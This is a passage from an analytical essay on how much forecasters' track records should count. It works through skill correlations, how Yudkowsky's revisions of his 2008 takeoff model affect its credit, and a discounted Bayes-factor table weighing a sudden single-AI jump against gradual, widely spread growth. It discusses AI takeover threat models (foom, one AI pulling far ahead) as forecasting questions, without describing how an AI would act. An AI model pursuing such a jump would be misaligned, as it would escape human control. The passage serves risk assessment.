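| Ranking by prediction-market earnings in one season and the next | 0.25 and 0.18 |
| Two sets of questions in a later tournament | 0.36 and 0.54 |
| Short-range and long-range calibration (Tetlock's 2005 study) | 0.53 |
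| Short-range and long-range discrimination (same study) | 0.44 |
| Calibration inside and outside a person's specialty (same study) | 0.39 |
| Discrimination inside and outside a person's specialty (same study) | 0.31 |

The figure of 0.75 is inflated because random halves mix questions from the same seasons. The figures at the bottom of the table are more relevant to deciding whom to trust about a new subject. Suppose a forecaster is two standard deviations better than average in their own field, which puts them in about the top 2%. If the relation is linear, we would expect them to be 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations better than average elsewhere, or roughly at the edge of the top quarter. That advantage is small on any single question but matters over many.

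Other signs of skill are mostly weaker. For measures that didn't use accuracy, the median correlation was 0.20. Correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.34 for tests of reasoning with numbers, and from 0.10 to 0.20 for tests of political knowledge. Experts' ratings of how relevant their own expertise was correlated with calibration at only 0.09. In Tetlock's study, fame correlated with overconfidence at 0.33, which matters here because every forecaster under discussion is a public figure.

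Past scores take time to become useful. In the follow-up tournament of 2018, they became better predictors than tests of intelligence and knowledge once about 20 questions had been settled. The 2008 debate provides only five or six settled claims, several of which are related, and none has a stated score.

Researchers have tried scoring people by how close their forecasts are to the crowd's when questions can't be settled for years. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a study of 175 forecasters and 11 events in which closeness to the crowd on some questions had a correlation of 0.44 with accuracy on others. The method looks useful for AI, but it would give low scores to anyone who saw something before the crowd did, and the argument over Yudkowsky is largely about whether he did.

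Some results are less encouraging about skill in general. *Human judgement forecasting tournaments*, a feasibility study with public-health practitioners in England during the COVID-19 pandemic, found minimal correlation between people's scores in two successive rounds. But only nine people took part in both, so a true correlation of 0.4 could easily have come out near zero. Using data on 9,694 forecasters, Schuler and colleagues point out that the ordinary Brier score lets people do better by waiting for more information before they answer, an advantage that late market prices for the Olympiad gold also had. Under scoring rules that take timing into account, the ranking of forecasters changes, and training in probability may no longer improve performance.

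The evidence is thinnest for forecasts decades ahead. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser, who found no good data on long-range forecasters and could not tell whether short-range skill carries over to long-range forecasts. It also cites niplav's finding that Metaculus predictions are less accurate on questions that run longer. That might only mean that longer questions are harder for everybody, in which case the best forecasters could still be more accurate than others.

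Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that, over about three years, superforecasters chosen for their past accuracy were only as accurate as the specialists in the 2022 risk tournament.

The tournament's organisers also reported that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones, so near-term scores could barely distinguish them from the rest. As the 2030 questions close, the Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term risk.

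Yudkowsky's risk estimate concerns a single question, very different from those on which forecasters have been scored in large numbers. The research supports giving a proven forecaster a little extra weight on this question, but not letting anyone's past accuracy, however good, outweigh a strong opposing argument.

### When the forecaster has changed the model

A record becomes less relevant when the forecaster gives up the model behind it. Because simple designs and the power of extra computation surprised him, Yudkowsky can now imagine developers scaling a system to somewhat above human ability without the self-improvement on which his 2008 argument relied. He also finds it more plausible that people could spend a while with such systems before any foom begins.

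The table sorts some of his earlier claims by their place in his revised view.

| Earlier claim | Place in the revised view | What the outcome still tests |
|---|---|---|
| Modest hardware is enough | Largely abandoned for present methods | His judgement |
| General ability needs an intricate design | Abandoned | His judgement |
| Fast gains need self-improvement | Loosened | His judgement, and the original foom argument |
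| Gains stay with the AI that makes them | Still matters if one AI is to pull far ahead | The model of a local jump |
| AI will pass human ability in a sharp jump | Kept | The model itself, once the answer is known |
| Cyc is nearly worthless | Kept, but hardly anyone now disagrees | Almost nothing about the future |

Whether a model should lose credit when a failed claim is revised depends on how closely that claim was tied to the rest of the model. Suppose that a reader of the 2008 debate who believed in a sudden jump would have given an 80% chance that modest hardware would be enough, and a gradualist would have given 40%. The heavy use of hardware then had a probability of 20% under the sudden-jump model and 60% under the gradualist one, so it counts three to one against the sudden jump. Yudkowsky can then keep the jump and drop the claim about modest hardware without further penalty,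 because the three-to-one ratio already accounts for the mistake. But that ratio still applies after the revision, so his supporters cannot restart the comparison from even odds on the ground that the new version fits the facts.

If the belief in cheap hardware had nothing to do with the jump, believers in both models should have been equally likely to hold it, and the miss counts only against Yudkowsky's judgement. Garfinkel gives some support for this reading. He thinks the AI of the time strongly influenced Yudkowsky's picture, and that AI was closer to ordinary programming than to machine learning. But Hanson was writing at the same time and gave more importance to hardware and content. The miss probably counts partly against Yudkowsky's judgement and partly against the jump model, because cheap hardware would also have made it easier for a small team to take everyone by surprise.

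The same reasoning applies to other forecasters. Hanson could give up his centuries-long timeline and keep his claim that growth will be widely spread, because that claim never depended much on the timeline. Cotra's corrected model can't be credited with predicting the rate of algorithmic progress, because she or others used that rate to correct it.

Willingness to revise might be a mark of skill. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that forecasters who updated often were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.32, while those who made large updates were less accurate, with a correlation of 0.45. By that standard, one big correction after ten years is not a good sign. But someone may make a large update only because their first estimate was bad, and the tournaments in that research asked questions that usually closed within months. Garfinkel gives a better example of revision in Holden Karnofsky,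 a grantmaker who publicly dismissed AI risk, changed his mind, and then wrote an analysis of why he had been wrong. Yudkowsky has done part of this in his remarks about computing power.

Yudkowsky's revision of his probability of doom deserves more scrutiny than his other revisions. He recalls putting it at around 50% in the early 2010s. If it was about 95% by 2022, his odds rose from 1:1 to 19:1 while he was also loosening several of his premises. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* notes that the early arguments for AI risk often began by establishing a sudden takeoff and based everything else on it.

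An estimate can reasonably rise even when some of the reasons for it fail, if other evidence has come in, such as disappointing progress in making AI safe. That evidence then has to justify the factor of 19. Yudkowsky's foresight about how soon AI would become capable can't justify it, because people who expect a good outcome may have shared that foresight.

### Turning a record into odds

A reader who wants to know how far a record supports one model over another can make the calculation explicit:

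1. State the disputed claim, and write down the odds the arguments alone seem to justify. Those odds shouldn't come from experts who have already taken the record into account, or it will count twice.
2. Choose a sample of settled questions and work out a Bayes factor for each, with the winner's probability on top.
3. For each question, estimate the chance that it bears on the disputed claim at all.
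4. Shrink each factor accordingly, allow for overlap between questions, and multiply.

Let B be the Bayes factor and r the chance of relevance. If the question is irrelevant, both models give the outcome the same probability and the factor is 1. The discounted factor is therefore

r × B + (1 − r) × 1

The Olympiad bet favoured Yudkowsky by a factor of 2. If there is a 10% chance that such a bet is relevant to how takeoff will go, the factor shrinks to 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 = 1.1.

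This formula tacitly assumes that if the question is irrelevant, believers in both models would have given the loser's probability, here 8%. If they would both have given the winner's 16% instead, the factor is 16 / (0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 16), or about 1.05. The choice of assumption matters little for a factor of 2, but a factor of 100 shrinks to 10.9 under the first assumption and 1.11 under the second. This is a reason to be wary of any conclusion that rests on one huge factor from a question of doubtful relevance.

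The next table compares the claim that a single AI will suddenly jump far ahead with the claim that growth will be gradual and widely spread. It uses the 2023 review's verdicts and the illustrative probabilities from the earlier scoring of the debate, and adds the Olympiad. The chances of relevance are guesses. Sharing has the highest because it bears directly on whether gains stay in one place, and Cyc has the lowest because it has little to do with speed.

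| Question | Model favoured | Bayes factor | Chance of relevance | Discounted factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing learned content | Gradual | 4 | 40% | 2.2 |
| Spread of improvements, given sharing | Gradual | 1.5 | 40% | 1.2 |
| Algorithms or computing power | Gradual | 4 | 20% | 1.6 |
| Value of Cyc | Sudden | 4 | 5% | 1.15 |
| AI or brain emulation first | Sudden | 1.8 | 10% | 1.08 |
| Olympiad gold | Sudden | 2 | 10% | 1.1 |

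The factors for the gradual model multiply to about 4.2 and those for the sudden jump to about 1.4, so the record favours the gradual model by roughly three to one. Without discounting, the ratio would have been 1.7 to one. Discounting raised it because most of Yudkowsky's wins were on questions that have little to do with a local jump.

A reader who started out thinking the gradual model twice as likely would now lower the probability of a sudden jump from 33% to about 14%. If that reader agrees with the critics that the verdict on shared content is unreliable, and leaves that question out, the figure is about 26%. Someone who started out 90% sure of a sudden jump would end at about 74% on the full table. The two readers' odds would still differ by a factor of 18, as they did before the readers looked at the record.
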